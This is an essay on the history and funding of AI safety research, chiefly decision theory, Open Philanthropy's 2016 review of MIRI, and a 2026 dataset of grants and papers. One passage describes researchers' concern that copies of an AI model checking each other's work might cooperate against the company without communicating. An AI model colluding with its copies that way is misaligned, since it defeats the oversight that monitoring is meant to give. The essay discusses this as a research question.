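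These discoveries were not wholly independent. Nearly everyone started from Nozick's puzzle, and Yudkowsky knew the work of Hofstadter and Drescher. But Gauthier approached the subject through moral philosophy and Dai through puzzles about copies of observers, so people with different interests reached similar conclusions.

But none of them made decision theory central to AI safety. Dai was writing about both subjects but didn't connect them, and he had even accepted the textbook view that two-boxing is rational. The institute's staff were looking for the theory and knew it had to do with AI, but they explored other directions. Drescher remained unconvinced by updateless theory. Dai suspects that without Yudkowsky, updateless theory would have been one proposal among many, and that for some time nobody would have thought of decision theory as an AI safety problem. This is the best evidence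 for the fluke argument, though much of it rests on Dai's memory.

Dai's comparison with the AI companies is weaker. They train neural networks, so they might have lost interest in decision theory even if Yudkowsky had founded them. They also aren't free of Yudkowsky's influence. In his history of the period, Dai notes that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first heard of artificial general intelligence in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000. A fair comparison would need a group that studied AI risk before large neural networks and had never heard of Yudkowsky, and such a group may not have existed.

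Academic philosophy is a better comparison. Philosophers had discussed Newcomb's problem for forty years before LessWrong opened, and causal decision theory became their standard view, but few of them were thinking about AI. Several people replied to Dai that anyone who thinks hard about digital minds, which can run as many identical copies, soon runs into these questions. Others said that researchers who expected intelligence to have a simple mathematical core would naturally have looked for it in decision theory. One person denied that luck played any part, arguing that before capable AI existed, only people who believed in doing mathematics about imaginary agents would have thought the danger could be dealt with in advance, so the field's most persuasive founder was bound to be someone like Yudkowsky.

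That last reply doesn't explain why decision theory in particular became central, because belief in mathematics could equally have led a founder to learning theory or software verification, both of which offered formal problems at the time. The more modest replies make it likely that some decision theory would have entered the field eventually, but they don't explain why it came first, or why Yudkowsky's circle treated it as something to solve before building anything while regarding the nature of morality as settled. The best available explanation is one founder's interests, helped by cumulative advantage once LessWrong had gathered people who shared them.

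Interest at the companies has also been greater than Dai thought. According to one reply, safety researchers there discuss decision theory when they consider whether copies of an AI would cover for each other. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another's work, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin, and they may cooperate against the company without communicating. Researchers at Anthropic tested language models on variants of Newcomb's problem in 2022 for roughly this reason, and the models tended to take one box. But the researchers wanted to know how existing models behave, whereas MIRI had wanted to know how an ideal agent should behave. They came to the question partly through others' work, since two of the eight sources linked in their passage on decision theory were posts on the Alignment Forum.

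## How a large funder judged agent foundations

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much the whole agent foundations agenda, which included decision theory, was worth. Donors seldom explain such decisions in public, but Open Philanthropy published its reasons and many of its expert reviews, and MIRI published the predictions it had made before seeing them. The episode is therefore a good test of whether donors fund research on its merits or impose their own view of it.

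### Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky first examined MIRI while he was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, as MIRI called itself until 2013. GiveWell (2010) accepted that AI carried enormous risks but did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

Karnofsky (2012) set out his objections in a post on LessWrong. The institute hoped to define a goal that an extremely powerful AI could safely pursue. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute believed it had succeeded and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its argument. He thought the risk was this high because the plan depended entirely on a theory that nobody could test first. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers often prove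 a system secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in its definition of security.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to follow it. He called such software a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would choose an action and carry it out. A superhuman tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier theory unnecessary. Some people had told him programmers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would not stop to apply the institute's theory. Companies have since built agents, so his answer to this objection matters more than his hope that tools would remain the norm.

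Karnofsky also doubted the institute itself. He thought it had few impressive endorsements, avoided tests of its abilities, and believed without good evidence that its members were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, 22% of that year's budget. He advised donors to withhold their money, which he thought would serve the institute's mission better than giving.

The institute's supporters engaged with Karnofsky's critique. It became the most upvoted article in LessWrong's history, according to the Alignment Forum page *Holden Karnofsky*. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute and later wrote Open Philanthropy's study of young fields, read a draft. He said the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing.

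In September 2016 Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's explanation of why he had changed his mind about the danger. He had wondered since 2007 why so few experts were worried, and had guessed that they had good reasons they hadn't bothered to explain, perhaps involving the difference between tools and agents. After getting to know AI researchers, seeing how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and hearing about the Puerto Rico conference, he concluded that they had no such reasons. Reading about the history of philanthropy also made him more hopeful about projects that rest on reasoning and offer few chances to test and adjust. He now agreed with MIRI that the problem was important, but that didn't settle whether MIRI's research would help solve it.

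### Five results and twelve reviewers

Nick Beckstead led the investigation of MIRI for Open Philanthropy, and Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risks, did much of the work of assessing MIRI's research agenda. MIRI sent them five results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to check, such as the claim that a distant digit of π is 7. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself, as it might have to before installing a new version of its software.

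None of the five was directly about decision theory, but MIRI thought the subjects were connected. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) pointed out that an AI deciding whether to cooperate with its copy has to consider outputs its program may not produce, so it needs a way to reason about mathematical claims that may be false.

Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional employee would contribute. This also excluded older papers on which one of its advisers, Paul Christiano, might have collaborated. The choice of papers may have hurt MIRI, because Open Philanthropy left out a game theory paper that Soares had offered and thought most likely to impress outside reviewers. He gave it at least a 40% chance of doing so, but it did not meet Open Philanthropy's other criteria.

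Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them read each written paper, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student supplied outside reviews. MIRI presented logical induction, a result on logical uncertainty, in person to Dewey and Christiano because it was still confidential. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda was supposed to make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

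The advisers judged most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summarised their view by comparing the whole output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

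One paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did much better. It enabled a proof-checking program to reason about programs that check proofs, which may in turn reason about others, to any chosen depth. This is difficult because Kurt Gödel proved that a powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so each additional layer needs a stronger assumption. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

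The two advisers who read this paper disagreed about its value for safety. One considered it about as promising as other safety research. The other called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but "less promising than usual", because they expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than on proving theorems.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It thought one could argue for any annual figure from nothing to $1.5 million, and chose an amount that would signal interest without a full endorsement.

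Open Philanthropy funded MIRI at all mostly because it thought it might be underrating the research. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had been writing in depth since 2001 about how to give a powerful AI the right goals, when hardly anyone else was. It was also unusually pessimistic about standard safety methods, and Open Philanthropy wanted some people in the field to look for ways those methods could fail. Part of the money compensated MIRI for its staff's time on the review.

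### MIRI's predictions and its reply

Before the reviews began, Soares wrote down how he expected outside reviewers to respond to the four written papers.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 10% | 65% | 25% |

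He was right that reviewers would not think much of the first two. "Optimal Predictors" got very mixed reviews, and the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar did far better than he expected.

A donor may learn little from a bad review of MIRI's work if MIRI could predict it. Suppose reviewers dislike unfamiliar research 80% of the time when it is good and 95% of the time when it is poor. A donor who starts out thinking that good and poor are equally likely should, after a bad review, still give the research a 0.80/(0.80 + 0.95) = 46% chance of being good, only slightly below the initial 50%. But researchers whose work is poor can also argue that their bad reviews were predictable, so MIRI still needed another way to show that its work was good.

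Soares offered an explanation that outsiders could check. "Inductive Coherence" showed how to assign probabilities that respect logic, so that the probabilities of two claims known to be incompatible never add up to more than 100%. "Asymptotic Convergence" showed how to learn from patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of π would consider a distant digit as likely to be 5 as 3. He said neither was very compelling alone, but simple versions of the two methods turned out to be incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. A reviewer who read only one of the papers would have missed this. When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable and acknowledged that its own explanations might have been weak.

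One professor or student on the outside panel wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that MIRI deliberately looked for questions poorly suited to established methods, since other people were neglecting them. He attributed most of the disagreement to two beliefs. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be harder to make advanced AI safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning, and easier for basic research to influence which kind of AI came first.

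Yudkowsky had made a more radical argument before the reviews. He wrote that when a MIRI proof looked difficult, MIRI's researchers were still confused about the subject. He expected the ideas that finally worked to be so simple that reviewers would think they could have had them. That may be true of many good ideas, but it gives a donor very little basis for judging the work, since a difficult result would be a sign of confusion and an easy one would look trivial.

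An effective altruist who had long been disappointed in MIRI wrote that he struggled to imagine a fairer hearing, since both Dewey and Christiano had worked with MIRI. Soares replied that he and Open Philanthropy had misunderstood each other. He had meant his low predictions to warn that these papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical output, but Open Philanthropy thought he meant that only the outside reviews would be uninformative. A summary Dewey wrote halfway through had also shown many places where he had understood something other than what Soares meant. Even if Soares was right about the research, an agenda that such patient readers could not follow was unlikely to become central outside MIRI's circle.

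### Dewey's estimate and the second grant

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) quantified his doubts about highly reliable agent design, the part of agent foundations that tries to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making completely, including decision theory. The best argument he had found for this work was that people may be unable to intervene once an advanced AI is running, that small mistakes in its design could be catastrophic, and that designers who lack a theory of how an AI should reason will probably make many such mistakes.

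Dewey agreed with much of this, including that causal decision theory was unsatisfactory for an AI. But he knew of no case where a complete theoretical description had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and he thought the theory had roughly a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI. Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of it either. Because of these doubts, he was about 20% confident that a mature version would help significantly if people did little other safety research.

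He then compared it with the alternative he favoured, training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He was about 75% confident that other research, particularly this alternative, was more promising than MIRI's. If the alternative worked, MIRI's theory would be of little use, so he lowered his estimate to about 10%. MIRI's staff were much more optimistic. Because they were thoughtful and had recognised the risks of AI early, he thought it would be a mistake to give their views only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own.

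Dewey thought more highly of MIRI's work on decision theory itself. He was fairly sure it was a very significant step forward in philosophical decision theory, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously had told him so. He was writing before Schwarz published his objections. He blamed the lack of wider interest among philosophers on social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't think the same problems explained why AI researchers ignored the rest of the agenda, because those researchers had readily taken up other problems from MIRI, such as how to build an AI that accepts correction. The comparison is fair, because MIRI's unusual style can't be the whole explanation if the same people were willing to adopt some of its ideas and not others.

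One reader replied that, given a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe, as many people as were available should work on MIRI's theory. Dewey was more cautious because he thought other safety research would attract more AI researchers to the field. He wanted enough work on the theory for the field to find out if he was wrong, and Open Philanthropy's money could make a difference because few others would pay for it. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

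Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate. Open Philanthropy attributed the decision largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety. It had not previously found a comparable researcher who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

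One reviewer's enthusiasm is weak evidence if the donor went looking for an enthusiast. If ten distinguished researchers each had a 10% chance of admiring a mediocre result, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them admired it. After the review, most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it was more confident that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. Having some chance of great value is a much lower standard than being probably useful, and it suits a donor willing to accept many failures for an occasional large success.

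### What MIRI did next

Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI despite their continuing disagreement. By 2021 it was doing so through a body called the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, according to a reader's comment on Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021). In that exchange, Beckstead and his colleague Joe Carlsmith questioned MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant about decision theory.

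Carlsmith had taken functional decision theory to be a version of causal decision theory that ignores what the agent has learned since the start. Garrabrant thought its main point was that a person should identify with the algorithm they run, not with their body. Demski regarded that point as nearly settled among people who had studied the subject. He thought it was still an open question whether agents should set aside what they have learned, and how they should reason about actions they do not take. Beckstead then asked how he could estimate how many extra votes his own would bring a candidate if similar people reason similarly. Demski suggested considering how closely their decisions were correlated with Beckstead's, but had no exact rule for which information to ignore.

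The reader wondered why a funder that doubted this research was suddenly studying it. Carlsmith said his interest was mostly personal, though he thought the topic had broader relevance, and he was writing a blog post about it. Both he and Beckstead were philosophers who had studied at Oxford and spent time at FHI. Decision theory had therefore found an audience even at a sceptical funder, among people whose education made it interesting to them, which fits the founders' explanation.

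By then MIRI was losing confidence in its own technical plans. Its engineering-heavy programme had largely failed, and in early 2024 it turned mainly to public communication and policy because it thought nobody was likely to solve the technical problem in time. This conclusion differed from that of Open Philanthropy's advisers because it also applied to the methods the advisers preferred. It fits what Soares argued in 2016. If people cannot make advanced AI safe without a theory, and the theory will not be ready, the remaining option is to persuade them not to build it.

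### Good judges or interested ones

The advisers' main forecast has held up well. Deep learning advanced quickly, and MIRI's theory has had little to do with it. In the debate under Ngo's *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), one early contributor wrote that agent foundations had little connection with making today's AI systems safe, and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". This person's work had supplied the main result of a MIRI paper on cooperation between programs, so the admission carries some weight. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Ngo also credits Christiano with correctly expecting that progress towards human-level AI would need no fundamentally new insight into intelligence and would be more gradual than Yudkowsky had predicted.

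But the advisers had a stake in the future they forecast, and they helped to bring it about. According to Ngo, Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors, partly on the grounds that safety research needed more capable models. Christiano worked on learning from human feedback, which other researchers then used in the systems that led to ChatGPT. Christiano has argued that the technique was not very important to ChatGPT's success, though Ngo finds this hard to believe. Deep learning would probably have prevailed without either of them, since many other people were working on it.

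The success of deep learning also supports only part of Dewey's comparison. He had a low opinion of MIRI's theory partly because he hoped AI systems could learn to reason in ways people approve of. Ngo argues that the engineering soon separated from the theory that was supposed to make it safe, and that someone who cared only about making models more capable would have done much the same work. Ngo now hopes to use agent foundations to make neural networks safe, and thinks Christiano's way of dividing up the field ruled this out too early. If he is right, the advisers correctly predicted how companies would build AI but misjudged which research it would need.

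The advisers' own recent work gave a more immediate reason to doubt their neutrality. In June 2016, less than three months before the grant, all four had published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the main rival to MIRI's agenda, and Open Philanthropy had already said that it wanted to fund related work. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center. Karnofsky once shared a home with Amodei. As in Holman and Bruner's model, a funder can favour one approach simply by choosing advisers who already believe in it. None of this shows that anyone judged dishonestly.

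In 2017, a commenter on Dewey's post complained that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, whereas Open Philanthropy had made a grant to OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei worked, apparently without consulting similar critics of OpenAI's approach. A person who appears to be Steinhardt replied that he was critical of deep learning himself and still liked the OpenAI grant. He added that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving away from it. He conceded that Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the OpenAI grant did not reflect well on the funder.

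In response, the commenter named several other people who knew MIRI's work, all from MIRI's own research forum. Three of them had joined MIRI since the review. They would have offset the bias with an opposite one, and the field was too small to have many judges who were both informed and neutral.

The outside professors had no obvious stake in the outcome, so their low opinion of most of the papers is good evidence that the advisers were not just protecting their own agenda. However, Beckstead had asked the professors about matters such as novelty, difficulty and what the results contributed to the theory of reasoning, and had left the four advisers to judge whether the research would reduce the risks of AI. Open Philanthropy's conclusion depended most on that judgment, which was also the one that the advisers' own commitments were most likely to influence.

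### How much the money decided

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, for the sake of variety and against the advice of most of its experts about the research itself. But MIRI was not close to collapse, so Open Philanthropy has only a weak claim to have kept alive an agenda that other funders would have neglected. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 and taken in $1.6 million. For 2016 it expected to receive $1.6–2 million without Open Philanthropy, about as much as it planned to spend, and it had at least $2.4 million in reserve. Another donor, Blake Borgeson, had recently given $300,000.

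Open Philanthropy had more influence over MIRI's growth. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, and four to six more would have increased its research staff by 57–86%. Soares wanted a budget of $3–4 million, which would have paid for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. After the renewal, Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. At $1.25 million a year, this implies a total budget of about $2.5 million, well short of what Soares wanted. If Open Philanthropy had withdrawn, MIRI would have had to find another donor for about half its costs or shrink.

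A large donor can also change what other donors do. If it gives $500,000 and the others give $500,000 less because they expect it to pay, the recipient gains nothing. Soares worried about this, and about donors who might treat Open Philanthropy's caution as a reason to give less. His critic thought such a mixed verdict might justify giving less. But Dewey and Beckstead included MIRI that year in a list of ten reasonably strong options for individual donors. Without records of who gave less and why, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

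More money might not have gone into the mathematics that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. In the debate under Ngo's retrospective, Dai argued that a larger grant in 2016 would have supported MIRI's plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team. His evidence was that MIRI had not clearly retracted the plan, which dated from around 2013, and that Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, had told him about its recruitment for a serious push towards human-level AI. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still held the plan in 2016. He also argued that the plan would at least have failed safely, because MIRI meant to solve agent foundations before building anything and would have had nothing dangerous to switch on if the mathematics proved too hard.

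## Whether money leads research or follows it

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI show how one donor treated one agenda, but not whether donors usually choose topics before researchers do or fund topics that researchers have already taken up. Answering this requires records of many grants and topics, which a dataset that appeared in July 2026 was meant to supply.

### A table of 323 events

The dataset lists 323 events in the history of AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations. It also lists the 129 organisations and individuals behind them. Its compiler gave each event a source, a topic and a reliability rating. The 79 grants of known size add up to $763.6 million.

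To measure research attention, the compiler searched titles and abstracts on arXiv for phrases associated with each of 23 topics. A separate search for all the phrases combined, counting each paper once, found 351 safety papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025.

The compiler then calculated how many papers to expect on each topic by multiplying its grants by the field's average number of papers per dollar. Interpretability had only $1.04 million in recorded grants and about 37 times as many papers as expected. Governance, agent foundations and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do) had fewer papers than expected.

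The compiler concluded that money and attention almost never arrive at the same time, and that topics develop in one of three ways. Some rise, such as interpretability, evaluations and AI control, which tries to stop a model from doing damage even if its goals are harmful. Others become ordinary engineering. Papers on learning from human feedback went from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, while safety researchers talked about it less because AI companies had made it routine. The rest fade, and the compiler includes agent foundations and FHI's broad research on humanity's future in this group. Foundational and strategic work made up 67% of events up to 2013 and 6% from 2024.

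Absorption is the most useful idea here, because someone who followed only the safety forums might have counted learning from human feedback as a failure. The percentages are less useful, because the 67% for the period up to 2013 is six of nine events, and the compiler collected recent events far more thoroughly than old ones.

### Testing the figure of 37

The ratio for interpretability is high because the recorded grants are small. Another $37 million in grants would bring it down to about one, and the records could be missing that much in several places.

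One source of money is company budgets, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind used to produce much of the best-known interpretability research. Investors also put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. The compiler recorded this investment but left it out of the comparison because investors expect a return. Excluding it makes sense in a study of philanthropy, but not in a study of who paid for the papers.

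Another $83.6 million in grants has no assigned topic, partly because some donors reported only a total for several kinds of technical research. If a little under half of that $83.6 million went to interpretability, the gap disappears.

The dataset's biggest omission is recent grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It made more than 200 of them in 2025, over twice as many as the dataset contains for the field's whole history. How they were divided between topics is uncertain, but the foundation's call for proposals, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), gives a hint. Seven of its 21 research areas were about making models more transparent. If those seven received a third of the $157 million, the ratio would fall from 37 to about 0.9, even allowing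 for the lower average number of papers per dollar. However, only one of the seven was among the eight areas the foundation most wanted to fund. If the seven received an eighth of the money, the ratio would be about 2.3.

The choice of keywords matters as much as the money. The compiler first searched for the word "interpretability" alone, which picked up many ordinary machine learning papers. Dropping that term cut the count severalfold. The search probably undercounts agent foundations, because the name is much newer than the work and researchers published much of the work on LessWrong. It finds almost nothing before 2024. Many governance researchers write reports for officials, which also seldom appear on arXiv. Agent foundations and governance may have looked overfunded mainly because the search missed what their researchers wrote.

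The figure of 37 is therefore poor evidence that interpretability flourished without money. Interpretability researchers probably had plenty of funding, at first from employers and investors and later from grants that are missing from the dataset.

### Which came first

A ratio of totals also doesn't show whether the money or the research came first, which matters more for deciding whether donors lead. The dated entries are better evidence of this order, which differs by topic.

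The number of papers on technical safety grew about sixfold between 2021 and 2024. Over the same years, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety fell from $81.7 million to $46 million by its own account, or to $28 million by the compiler's count. Some of the 2021 grants must have paid for later work, but a shrinking budget probably doesn't explain most of the growth. When the foundation, the largest donor, did expand in 2025, it was following the research. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, explained that better AI models had made safety experiments more practical. He thought the field now had promising approaches but lacked money and people.

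Donors moved early in AI governance. Recorded spending rose from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. The first increase was proportionally larger and came almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, although the compiler attributes the boom to ChatGPT. The compiler's claim of a 46-fold rise since 2018 is less convincing because it starts from $0.4 million and the yearly figures skip 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy centre at Georgetown University.

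Money also came first in AI control. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research, a new safety organisation, $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million the next year. The dataset lists both grants under AI control, but Redwood did not have a formal agenda for control until 2023. Redwood, not the foundation, came up with the idea. A donor can greatly influence a field in this way without having any opinion about which ideas should win.

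### One foundation and many governments

The compiler also claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The dataset lists $339 million from governments, nearly half of it from Britain's AI Safety Institute, and $177 million in itemised grants from Open Philanthropy over its whole history. But Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers, puts Coefficient Giving's donations in 2025 at $409 million, more than the dataset's total for all governments in all years.

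Much of the gap comes from how the compiler entered the money. Coefficient's itemised grants are a small sample, and its yearly totals stop at 2024. For governments, the dataset often records a programme's whole budget at once. Canada's entry is C$50 million over five years (about $7 million a year), and Australia's is A$29.9 million over four (about $5 million a year). Adding the British institute's annual budget of roughly £50 million brings the three to about $75 million a year. Even if every other government programme in the dataset had spent its entire budget in 2025, the total would be about $200 million.

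Manifund's figure slightly overstates Coefficient's spending on AI safety, since $85 million of it came from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. The other $324 million is still well above $200 million. Governments have become important funders, but on these numbers they have not overtaken philanthropy.

The table gives Manifund's estimates, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
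|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation, which works mainly in Europe and Asia | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons, a joint fund started in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
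| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

The list leaves out governments, companies' own research and some smaller donors, such as the Future of Life Institute, which gave $7.1 million in 2025. It also leaves out the $250 million worth of computing that the chipmaker NVIDIA has promised over five years. Coefficient's 2025 figure excludes any grants it has not published, and its $1 billion for 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics. Some money appears twice because one funder gives it through another.

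The fall from 72% to 54% also depends partly on a forecast of grants from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. If it gave nothing in 2026, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

### How donors choose

Coefficient's staff find most of its grants themselves. They look for promising people, sometimes recruit a founder for an organisation that does not yet exist, and investigate before deciding. The 2016 review of MIRI was an unusually elaborate investigation. Staff can act on knowledge that would not appear in an application, but very few people make these decisions. Late in 2025 the foundation's technical safety team had three grant investigators and was giving away more than $140 million a year, or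 about $47 million per investigator.

Grant decisions have since become faster, and the grants larger. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that year. They include its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on the theory and practice of alignment.

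An open call lets strangers apply, though the donor still sets the topics. Applicants to the 2025 call first sent a 300-word expression of interest, which the foundation aimed to answer within two weeks. Strong applicants then wrote a full proposal, and the foundation hoped to decide within about two months of the first application. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. The foundation acknowledged that its 21 research areas were biased towards subjects its evaluators knew. It also warned of a high bar in three of them. Two of those three, conceptual work on AI risk and wholly new approaches to superintelligence, would cover much of agent foundations.

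The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, delegates more of the judgement. It recruits temporary recommenders, who draw curves estimating how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant as the applicant's budget grows. According to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, the donors draw similar curves for the recommenders to show how much money they would trust each one with. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, while the recommenders argue and revise their estimates. According to the fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that every recommender is excited about. The donors make the final decisions.

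Suppose three judges have $3 million for four projects, each of which costs $1 million. They score the projects from 0 to 10.

| Project | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Training course | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision theory | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A staff team that funds the projects with the highest averages will choose the first three. An open call for evaluations, interpretability and training will probably fund the same three, since a decision theorist has little reason to apply. In a simplified version of the Fund's process, each judge controls $1 million and spends it where they think it would do the most good. Ann funds decision theory and Ben funds evaluations. Cara sees that evaluations are already funded, so she funds interpretability. The training course gets nothing, although two of the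 three judges thought it far better than decision theory.

If Ben and Cara think the decision theory project would do serious harm and score it −8, Ann still funds it unless somebody can stop her. In 2026 the Fund faced disputes of this kind over 30 to 35 grants. It asked a panel of outside organisations for non-binding opinions on them, and some applications that its evaluators had recommended did not go forward. The head of the company that runs the process acknowledged that this had caused confusion and a backlash from some evaluators.

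Even so, the donors had given up real control. The organisers expected one of the 2026 round's three tracks to distribute $2–4 million, but its recommendations came to $31.2 million. Defenders of quick, delegated decisions also point out that unspent money does no good. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of the Fund's occasional recommenders could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and did not see why Coefficient needed so many experienced investigators to find them.

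### Three shocks to the money

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research it funded. Its Future Fund had announced about $160 million for AI safety, according to the July dataset, but the named grants from February to August 2022 totaled only $18.7 million. Some recipients later had to return money.

The field as a whole barely slowed. The number of safety papers rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving rose from $18 million to $33 million by its own count, or to $42 million by the compiler's. That increase was about as large as everything FTX had given. Redwood had received $6.6 million from FTX, and its funding from Open Philanthropy halved in 2023, but its control agenda took shape that same year. Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025. This fits the prediction that good work attracts other donors.

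But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and the interest that followed could have hidden a large loss. FTX had also been giving grants for only about half a year, so few research programmes had come to depend on it. Individuals fared worse than research topics did. One effective altruist recalled that many people had left their jobs to start safety organisations, then found more applicants competing for roughly the same amount of money as before. A fairer test of whether money leads research would compare applicants FTX had paid with similar ones it had approved but not yet paid.

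The second shock came in 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding several areas. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and it supplies most of Coefficient's money. The cuts affected research on whether AI systems could be sentient, many Republican-leaning and foreign think tanks, and organisations in the rationalist community around LessWrong, such as MIRI, among others.

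Several of these found other support. Longview Philanthropy says it helped to launch digital sentience as a field in 2025, and Macroscopic lists the welfare of AI systems among its priorities. Astralis, which supports governance work in Europe and Asia, had raised more than $60 million by August 2026. LessWrong's operators launched Lightcone Commons that summer. Its donors included Moskovitz, whose foundation had dropped the rationalists' organisations two years earlier. Two of MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, were among the evaluators who would help to distribute the money.

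This suggests that a topic can survive the loss of its largest donor if it has other wealthy supporters. It does not show how much research people abandoned in the meantime, and none of these funders has published a figure for digital sentience. MIRI is a poor test because it had already decided, for its own reasons, to move from research to policy. Good Ventures also chose which topics to stop funding, so its withdrawal is a weaker natural experiment than FTX's collapse.

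The third shock is a large amount of new wealth, most of which has not arrived. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources at Anthropic. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund with no announced timetable for giving them away. Employees have pledged around $23 billion in shares, which the company matches at up to three to one. The founders have made separate pledges that are not legally binding, and Anthropic's filing describes these as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

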